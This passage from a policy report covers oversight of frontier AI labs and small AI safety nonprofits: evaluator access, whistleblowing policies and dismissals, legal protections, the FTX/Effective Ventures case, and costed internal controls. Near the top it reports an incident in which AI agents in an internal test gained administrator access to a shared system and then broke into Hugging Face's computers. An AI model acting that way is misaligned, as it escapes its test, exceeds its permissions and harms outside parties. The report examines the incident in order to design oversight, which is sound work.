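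| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Not settled | Not settled | Nobody outside the company |
| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Anthropic admits METR, whose donors pay | Similar to an employee's | METR, after redactions | Anthropic |
| METR on the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI invited METR, whose donors paid | Six days on site, within a set scope | METR, after redactions | OpenAI |
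| Amodei's November proposal | Would depend on the law | Inside the lab | Would depend on the law | The government could block risky training |

Unlike METR, the two boards can stop a release, but they tell the public little, while METR publishes a good deal. A lab could easily send evaluators' unredacted findings straight to its independent directors, who should agree in advance how the company must respond to each finding. For example, if an evaluator concludes that a model may have crossed an early warning threshold, the company might have to pause the next stage of training until the directors vote to resume.

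Selection and redaction are harder for a lab to fix on its own. A regulator, or a fund that several labs pay into, could assign the evaluators, as the reformed system in Gujarat did. When a lab and an evaluator disagree about a redaction, someone with security clearance and no stake in the company could decide.

The power to stop releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because the agents were running in an internal test. OpenAI had paused some evaluations around July 5, after agents overloaded the shared software store and staff found that some had gained administrator access to it. The company approved a restart on July 7, and the agents began breaking into Hugging Face four days later. The danger is easier to see in hindsight, but a restart after a security breach is a natural point to require approval from someone outside the team that wants to resume.

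## What frontier AI labs have: dissent channels and protection from retaliation

Directors and outside evaluators often learn of a problem at a lab only because someone who works there tells them, so how useful they are depends partly on whether staff can raise concerns, inside or outside the company, without losing their jobs or shares.

### From exit agreements to published policies

Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing equity that had already vested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. The practice became public in May 2024, and OpenAI backed down. According to The Information, the company has since removed the policy.

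In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they wrote, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

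A month later, insiders said OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI denied ever barring such disclosures. That October, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal reporting policy. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 and published its own policy in December 2025.

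Meta still enforces such a clause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that an arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company. Each breach could cost her $50,000.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) took effect on January 12, 2026. It divides concerns into two kinds and handles them differently.

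| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Unsafe model behavior, weak safeguards, noncompliance with OpenAI's safety framework |
| What happens | An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule | The Compliance team asks experts whether the right people decided with enough information |
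| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
| Timing | Acknowledgment within two business days (a target), update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends |
| Who else may hear | The board's audit committee | Senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee |

Mission-justified misconduct could be treated as either an intentional breach or a disagreement. Suppose a researcher tells Compliance that managers left a failed safety test out of a report to a regulator. Compliance investigates if it sees an intentional breach, but if it sees a disagreement about whether the test was relevant, it may only check that the right people made the decision. Managers who omitted the test to protect the project would probably describe it as a judgment about relevance.

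The policy also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether OpenAI made it "with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning" and after real debate. This is reasonable advice for everyday disputes, since most disagreements about safety are probably honest ones that no investigator could settle. But good intent is a poor test for misconduct committed for a cause, because the people who commit it usually mean well.

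OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers subtle penalties such as isolating someone, and it protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could present a retaliatory bad review as ordinary feedback. For some types of concern, OpenAI may ask the person who raised it about retaliation 30 to 45 days after the case closes, but a lost promotion might not show up until months later.

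OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to any government authority without telling the company first. This does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. The policy protects disclosures to the press only in its section on the European Union, under limited conditions. Elsewhere it lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so an employee who works with evaluators needs to know exactly what OpenAI has authorized them to share.

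The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports and campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, published a preliminary assessment of OpenAI's policy, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. But it could not tell how independent the Compliance team is from lawyers and executives, and it found no way to appeal. It also questioned whether employees could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate in court, since most US technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see their own lawyer before using a company's channel.

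### Anthropic's channels

Anthropic lists three ways for staff to report safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Its published whistleblowing policy covers only the anonymous channel. Separate policies, which were not public when Anthropic released this one, cover other misconduct.

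According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports at Anthropic go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Cofounders held both posts at the time, so a report about a decision the founders shared would reach someone with a stake in it. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish the policy without a scandal or regulator forcing it to. It also noted that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to publicly promise to monitor and review its channel, and that outside evaluators can apparently use the channel.

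Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law. Its public summary does not make clear whether employees can also use the anonymous channel to report breaches of that framework. Employees should not have to work out which document a manager violated before they know where to report the violation.

### How the labs score

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rated nine companies' whistleblowing policies in July 2026. It scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn mostly from international standards and EU law, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Missing information scored zero, so the ratings measure openness as well as policy quality.

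| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring, training and record-keeping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

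The differences among the top three are too small to justify ranking them. OpenAI, for example, scored zero for anonymous two-way contact, although its policy says Compliance can communicate with anonymous reporters. Full marks on that item would raise its overall score to about 5.6. Google has not published a full policy, so its score relies heavily on survey answers that outsiders cannot check.

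Meta's score rose from 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, but the company was still developing its procedure for reporting AI risks. The institute also warned that Meta's treatment of former staff undermines its written policy. Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The monitoring row is the most worrying. No company scored anything for tracking how well its channel works, for example by counting retaliation cases or measuring how long investigations take. The ratings therefore compare written promises, and a company could score well even if its employees don't trust its channel.

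### The October 2026 dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It said "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

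The three published a letter on October 8, and each described what OpenAI had told them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was told in person, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting work, and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it.

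Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article co-written by AIWI's founder. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three also denied leaking concerns about a new model to a news outlet.

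OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. By October 9 it had not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders could not tell what information each person had allegedly mishandled, who received it, or what the rules allowed Korbak to tell METR. OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold some of this, such as privacy, security or the risk of a lawsuit.

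The public facts fit at least three explanations. The three employees may have broken clear rules that OpenAI enforces against everyone. They may have broken rules that OpenAI usually overlooks, and it may have enforced them this time because of their contact with evaluators. Or they may have done nothing wrong. An independent investigator could help distinguish these explanations by checking how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar mistakes. The timing alone is not enough to tell, because people who work closely with outsiders have more chances both to annoy management and to mishandle information.

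The dismissals can discourage other staff whatever the motive was, because people act on what they believe happened. Employees who don't know which rule a colleague broke can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so they can reduce their risk only by telling evaluators less. Employees also have a lot to lose. Self-reported data in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity.

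A lab could reduce this fear by giving each evaluator's contacts a written list of what they may share. It could also have an outside lawyer report to the independent directors before the lab dismisses any of those contacts.

An earlier dismissal at OpenAI is also in dispute. In January 2026, the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. A company would also find it hard to prove that it did not retaliate, at least while its evidence stays private.

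### Dissent by leaving

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the industry after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon argued that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

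Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and the speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify at a hearing on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

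Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He objected to the race itself rather than a specific breach, so a hotline could hardly have resolved his concern. Resigning gave him a large audience, but it meant he would not be there to notice if Anthropic did start cutting corners.

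Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. This is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak frankly in public. But the company itself warns of catastrophic risk, so an employee's public criticism of a particular release would be a harder test.

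### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of frontier labs from retaliation when they tell the authorities that their company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reports a concern. According to AIWI, they must send directors quarterly reports on the channel and tell staff about their rights every year. OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise the monthly updates, quarterly reports or annual notices, though the company may provide them in practice.

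The protection covers only employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks, a smaller group than an earlier bill would have protected. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and arises in one of the ways the law lists. An Illinois measure, SB 315, has matching provisions on retaliation and anonymous reporting.

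Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned a government agency in June 2026 that the company's agents might escape a test and break into another firm's computers. SB 53 probably would not have protected them unless they could point to a violation of the act or foresee harm on that scale. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any other law would have. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", but private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing.

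They name New York as the only state whose law protects more than reports of legal violations. But LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) cites an Illinois law that also protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. So an employee's protection can depend on the state they work in.

Ganz and Koch explain that states do not consistently protect warnings that employees give as a normal part of their work, which is a further problem for staff whose job is to find risks. If an employee is accused of leaking to an evaluator, saying that the conversation was part of their job may be a good defense, but it may also weaken their claim as a whistleblower. Foreign staff who are dismissed also risk losing their visas, which can make it harder to stay and fight a case.

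The EU protects a wider group, including former employees, contractors, suppliers and job applicants. In limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent, it also protects people who go public. These protections apply to breaches of the EU's AI Act only from August 2, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The EU has also set up a secure tool for reporting AI companies. But its rules cover reports of breaches of EU law, so they don't protect people who report dangers that the law does not yet address.

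The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of that gap in the United States. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

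In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both proposals were still pending in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to close the remaining gaps in them. If Congress passes neither before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Transformer reports that executives fear staff might release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Limiting protected reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company would address much of this concern. The requirement that a danger be specific should also exclude most general complaints that a lab is moving too fast. But an analyst quoted by Transformer doubts that "public health" would clearly cover less familiar risks, such as highly persuasive AI systems.

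### What each lab has, lacks or has not disclosed

The table is based on the labs' own documents and on assessments by AIWI and the Future of Life Institute. A feature marked "Not disclosed" may still exist.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy published | Only for its safety framework | Yes | No | No | No |
| Covers breaches of the lab's safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not disclosed |
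| Anonymous two-way contact | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Recipient independent of management | No, an executive | Not shown | Largely, by its own account | Not shown | Not shown |
| Deadlines for replying | Not disclosed | For misconduct only | Little disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Appeal to an independent body | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
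| Regular public figures on reports and outcomes | No | No | No | No | No |

Publishing yearly figures on reported concerns would be an easy improvement, and Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already do it. The figures should include how many people who reported concerns still work at the company a year later.

Letting staff report directly to independent directors would do more than the current channels to expose misconduct that senior managers believe the mission justifies. At OpenAI, the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's safety committee, and at Anthropic an executive receives the concern first. Either board could set up an inbox that only its independent directors can read, without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

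## A workable set of checks for a small AI safety nonprofit

A typical AI safety nonprofit has about ten staff and may have only a board for oversight, while frontier labs also have compliance teams, in-house lawyers and board committees. Most of the checks that suit a small nonprofit take a few hours of someone's time rather than a new hire, but several depend on finding people outside a small circle.

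### What makes these organizations different

The figure of about ten staff per organization comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts the equivalent of 604 full-time staff at 67 active technical organizations and 500 at 49 others. The average is rough because many of the staff numbers are guesses from team pages and LinkedIn, and the list includes safety teams inside large labs. In an organization that small, one person may handle all the money.

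The concentration of funding is better documented. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025. Of that, $409 million (72 percent) came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The share is approximate because some grants may be counted twice. Manifund expects other funders to give more in 2026, which would bring Coefficient Giving's share closer to half.

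Funders that look separate can also share a donor. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another large funder. Grantees can advise on each other's grants too. The research nonprofit FAR.AI names SFF among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and it sits on a panel that advises SFF's organizers on proposed grants but doesn't decide them. Nothing suggests that FAR.AI has misused this role.

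The evidence on friendships and boards is thinner. Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* describes overlapping social and professional relationships and a small pool of people willing to serve as directors. METR's disclosure about its staff's social ties, described earlier, is consistent with this. But the common belief that colleagues in this field often share homes, and that the same people sit on one another's boards, is mostly an impression, since no survey covered here measures it. A nonprofit can at least ask its own directors and managers to list such ties once a year.

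### FTX and Effective Ventures

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of its donors fund AI safety. Effective Ventures (EV) is a pair of charities, one British and one American, that were the legal home of about a dozen of the movement's projects, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. EV was far larger than a typical AI safety nonprofit, with combined budgets of more than $100 million. It is still the most useful case because its funders, friends and trustees overlapped and outsiders later examined the result.

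The fraud took place at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2019 and that went bankrupt in November 2022. A jury found that he had defrauded customers and investors of billions of dollars, and he received a 25-year sentence. According to the appeals court, he reassured customers while transferring billions for his own use and falsifying records (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). People disagree about whether he also thought the cause justified this. Prosecutors said some of the money went to charity, and some effective altruists think the movement's style of reasoning played a part.

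EV accepted grants from FTX's philanthropy, and two of its British trustees held positions there. Nick Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation, and the philosopher William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its main fund.

People had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried years earlier, when he ran the trading firm Alameda Research. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, four executives asked him to resign in April 2018. In a planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees. TIME's sources say that Alameda's cofounder and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. None of the people who gave these warnings described a specific crime or foresaw a fraud on that scale.

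Bankman-Fried was also on the board of one of the EV charities, then called the Centre for Effective Altruism, until 2019. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reports that the charity's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices but took no action, according to a person with knowledge of the discussions.

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) recalls hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless and a bad manager, and that Alameda would fail. When Alameda and FTX prospered and leading investors backed them, he thought either the critics had been wrong or Bankman-Fried had matured. Some critics apparently agreed, since several former Alameda staff later used FTX or worked with its philanthropy. MacAskill says several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment checked his account and found it accurate.

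The two accounts leave open how clearly anyone told MacAskill about dishonesty. But FTX's success was evidence only against the prediction that the business would fail, not evidence that Bankman-Fried had been truthful with investors. Someone with no stake in his donations might have considered the two questions separately.

Later worries did not reach the right people either. In a reply to MacAskill, a commenter recalled estimating in late 2021 that FTX's customers had a 10 percent chance per year of losing money, because of hacks or bad investments rather than fraud. The commenter told one person about several concerns, and that person later forgot most of them. An early Alameda employee also told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing discouraged criticism from people who hoped to work in the movement.

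### What the investigations found

EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, read tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud, according to Robinson (2023), in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the work, confirmed that summary. EV decided not to publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell how the investigators judged leaders' handling of the earlier warnings.

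The Charity Commission, Britain's charity regulator, examined the British charity for 17 months. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse, and found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX money. Effective Ventures (2024) said the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing", but the Commission also reported weaknesses. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before the collapse. It was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees with FTX roles were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. Staff had not followed or regularly reviewed the charity's financial policies as its income grew.

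The two charities paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the total they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, adds that some projects had spent money the FTX Foundation promised but never paid.

Before the collapse, both boards had made executive decisions themselves. Afterward, both appointed chief executives, and every board member was replaced. EV hired more experienced finance staff, asked directors to declare conflicts of interest before each vote, let staff write anonymously to the boards and began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson doubts that these donor checks would have uncovered FTX's fraud, since that would have taken at least an expert audit. The boards later decided to turn EV's projects into independent organizations, so that one project's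 legal trouble would no longer threaten the others.

EV also put more weight on operational experience and integrity when choosing new directors. But it still consulted the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team about candidates and let project leaders object to finalists. Both steps can uncover useful information, but they also give people the board oversees some influence over who joins it.

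### The dispute over a public investigation

Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from EV's board, wants an investigation of the movement's mistakes over FTX, "done externally and shared publicly". According to *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*, she believes some leaders ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried.

Robinson thinks another investigation would probably fail. Much has already come out in court and in the press, and people with private information have little reason to share it with an investigator who will publish it. An insider running the investigation would not be credible, and an outsider might misunderstand the movement. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

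Robinson's practical objections are serious, but he led one of the organizations that such an investigator would examine. Kagan's main point stands, because a finding that nobody knew of a crime does not show whether leaders handled the warnings well. One difficulty was that EV hired Mintz partly to prepare for possible lawsuits, and publishing the details could have waived legal privilege. An organization that wants to publish an investigation's findings should commission the investigation separately from its legal defense and agree in advance what the investigator may release.

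### Seven checks and what they cost

The costs below are all assumptions, for a hypothetical nonprofit with 12 staff, a budget of $2.5 million and a five-member board. Staff time costs $100 an hour including benefits, an ombudsperson $200 and a lawyer $500. The two parts of the accountant's work have separate rows.

| Check | Outside cost per year | Staff hours per year | Total | Keep if only $25,000 is available? |
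|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two socially independent directors | $6,000 | 40 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Second signature on payments | $0 | 25 | $2,500 | Yes |
| Accountant's spot check of records | $3,000 | 15 | $4,500 | Yes |
| Accountant's review of the annual accounts | $7,000 | 25 | $9,500 | No |
| Shared outside ombudsperson | $4,000 | 10 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Two weeks' covered leave for two people | $3,000 | 40 | $7,000 | No |
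| Written exception rule | $1,000 | 10 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Funder disclosure | $0 | 10 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Total | $24,000 | 175 | $41,500 | $25,000 |

**Independent directors.** The board recruits independent directors and lets any two directors block decisions on a short list, as described in the section on boards. Each independent director serves unpaid for about 50 hours a year, including a private conversation with every staff member. The $6,000 covers advertising and eight hours with a lawyer who works for the board. A crisis would take much more time. EV's boards, for example, met for an hour twice a week for many months.

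Two commenters on Robinson's post tallied the major issues at EV and found that outside experts helped in some cases and did worse than insiders in about as many. This is a reason to recruit outsiders carefully, but the tallies concerned competence, not willingness to refuse.

**A second signature.** The bank account requires one person to enter each payment above $1,000 and another to approve it after seeing the invoice. The approver also confirms that the grant paying for it has arrived, which would have stopped EV's projects from spending money they had been promised but had not received. An independent director approves payments to the chief executive, or to relatives or housemates of anyone at the nonprofit. At 25 payments a month and five minutes each, this takes 25 hours a year.

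The independent directors choose **an outside accountant**, who reports to them. For the spot check, the accountant picks 25 payments and three reports to funders from complete lists and compares them with the original records. An accountant can see whether a reported test result matches the log, but not whether the test was any good. The review of the annual accounts is separate from the spot check and less thorough than an audit. California requires a full audit for charities with yearly revenue of $2 million or more, excluding government grants, so a nonprofit of that size there would have to budget for one separately.

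**Ten nonprofits could share an ombudsperson**, each buying 20 hours a year from the same person, whom no single chief executive could dismiss. The ombudsperson would advise staff in confidence and, with their permission, take serious concerns to the independent directors. In the survey of US federal employees described earlier, about 4 percent of all respondents had reported wrongdoing in the past year. At that rate, a 12-person organization would have about one report every two years, and ten organizations of that size would have about five a year. A year without reports is normal at one nonprofit, but a year without reports at all ten would be a reason to test whether the channel works. The ombudsperson might also notice when people at several organizations are worried about the same donor, which nobody did in the case of FTX.

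**Covered leave.** The person who handles the money and the person who controls access to sensitive systems each take two consecutive weeks off with their logins disabled. An outside bookkeeper does 30 hours of the financial work, and a colleague or someone on loan from another nonprofit covers the systems.

**The exception rule** described in the section on rules needs three independent directors. If the nonprofit has only two, one is on call, the other is the deputy, and the ombudsperson reviews any exception they grant. The outside cost is two hours of a lawyer's time to keep the text up to date.

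**Funder disclosure.** Once a year, the nonprofit publishes a list of every funder that gave more than $25,000. The list shows each funder's share of the budget and any job, advisory role or close personal tie linking it to a director or manager. If a funder passes on other people's money, the list also names its main donors if the nonprofit knows them. This disclosure matters most for organizations that evaluate labs. For example, FAR.AI lists the AI Safety Fund as a supporter, and an association of frontier labs supports that fund.

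The evidence behind these checks is uneven, and any of them can turn into a formality.

| Check | Strength of evidence | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Moderate: correlations, mostly from companies | They hear about staff concerns only from the chief executive |
| Second signature | Weak: reasoning, with no direct test covered here | Approvals take seconds, or both people use one login |
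| Outside accountant | Strong for theft: randomized trials of audits. Weak for misconduct for a cause | Management picks the sample |
| Shared ombudsperson | Moderate for hotlines, which are linked to fewer lawsuits. None for sharing one | New staff cannot name the ombudsperson |
| Covered leave | Weak: correlations and bank guidance | The absent person still answers work messages |
| Exception rule | Weak: case inquiries and reasoning | Requests arrive after the act |
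| Funder disclosure | Weak: the EV case, plus a correlation for conflict-of-interest policies | The list names funds but never the donors behind them |

### What to keep for $25,000

If the board has only 1 percent of the budget to spend on these checks, it should drop the review of the annual accounts and the covered leave. The independent directors are the most important check to keep, because an accountant or ombudsperson who finds a problem needs to tell someone with the power to act. The ombudsperson and the spot check give those directors information that does not come through the chief executive. The second signature, the exception rule and the disclosure together cost $5,500.

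A nonprofit that cuts part of the accountant's work can still keep the spot check, the kind of audit with the strongest evidence. In the randomized trials, outsiders compared claims with original records or real conditions, as the spot check does. The accounts review and covered leave are both better at exposing theft than at exposing a one-time false report.

This choice leaves the nonprofit more exposed to ordinary theft. An organization that passes large grants on to others should instead keep the leave and the accounts review and give up the ombudsperson and some of the directors' legal advice. Even then it would need more than $25,000.

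### What funders could require or pay for together

Funders could pay all the outside costs without much difficulty. At $24,000 each, the 116 organizations in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* would need about $2.8 million a year, or 0.5 percent of the funding Manifund lists for 2025. The actual total would differ because some of the 116 are teams inside labs and others have far more than 12 people.

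A joint fund could hire several ombudspersons, keep a list of accountants and assign them at random, and advertise for directors across the field. It could also train bookkeepers to cover for staff on leave. A funder acting alone could require an organization to have two socially independent directors and publish a list of its funders as conditions of a large grant. The funder should promise not to cut a grant merely because the organization reported its own mistake, since organizations would otherwise have a reason to hide mistakes.

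One dominant funder could end up controlling the checks as well as the money. Staff might then hesitate to tell the ombudsperson about a friendship between their chief executive and the funder's program officer. Several funders should therefore pay into the joint fund, and people who don't work for any of them should run it. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues more generally against relying on a single large funder. A second large funder would also give a nonprofit another possible source of money after it refused an improper request from the first.

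Funders need checks too. SFF's organizers admitted that their 2026 process had caused confusion and that they had not facilitated some grants that evaluators recommended. Coefficient Giving sets a better example by donating its stakes in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees work on.

### The objection that controls slow urgent work

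The full set of checks takes 175 hours, less than 1 percent of the working time of 12 people. This matters because people who expect powerful AI within a few years may feel they cannot spare time for paperwork. Most of the checks run alongside the work, so staff can start an experiment without waiting for the accountant. The second signature and the exception rule can delay a decision, but usually by hours.

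The objection is stronger against badly designed controls. After FTX collapsed, EV restricted what staff and directors could say in public. Robinson believes the policy was too cautious and damaged trust, though it may have prevented lawsuits. Robinson also worries that directors now recuse themselves more often than they need to. A nonprofit should therefore review its controls each year and remove any that delay work without giving anyone new information.

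Putting off reforms can take more time than it saves. EV had begun to discuss reforms before FTX collapsed but made most of them afterwards, when it was paying lawyers extra to work quickly. The $750,000 or more that it spent on the Mintz investigation and related work would pay for the full set of checks for 18 years, although these checks would not have prevented FTX's fraud. If a serious breach would cost the 12-person nonprofit a year's budget, the $25,000 set would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a breach by one percentage point, but nobody has measured whether it would do so.

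A three-person organization in its first year could begin with the second signature, the funder disclosure and one independent director. It should decide at the start when to add the rest, for example when it hires a sixth person or its budget passes $1 million. EV grew to about a dozen projects while still using systems built for a much smaller organization.
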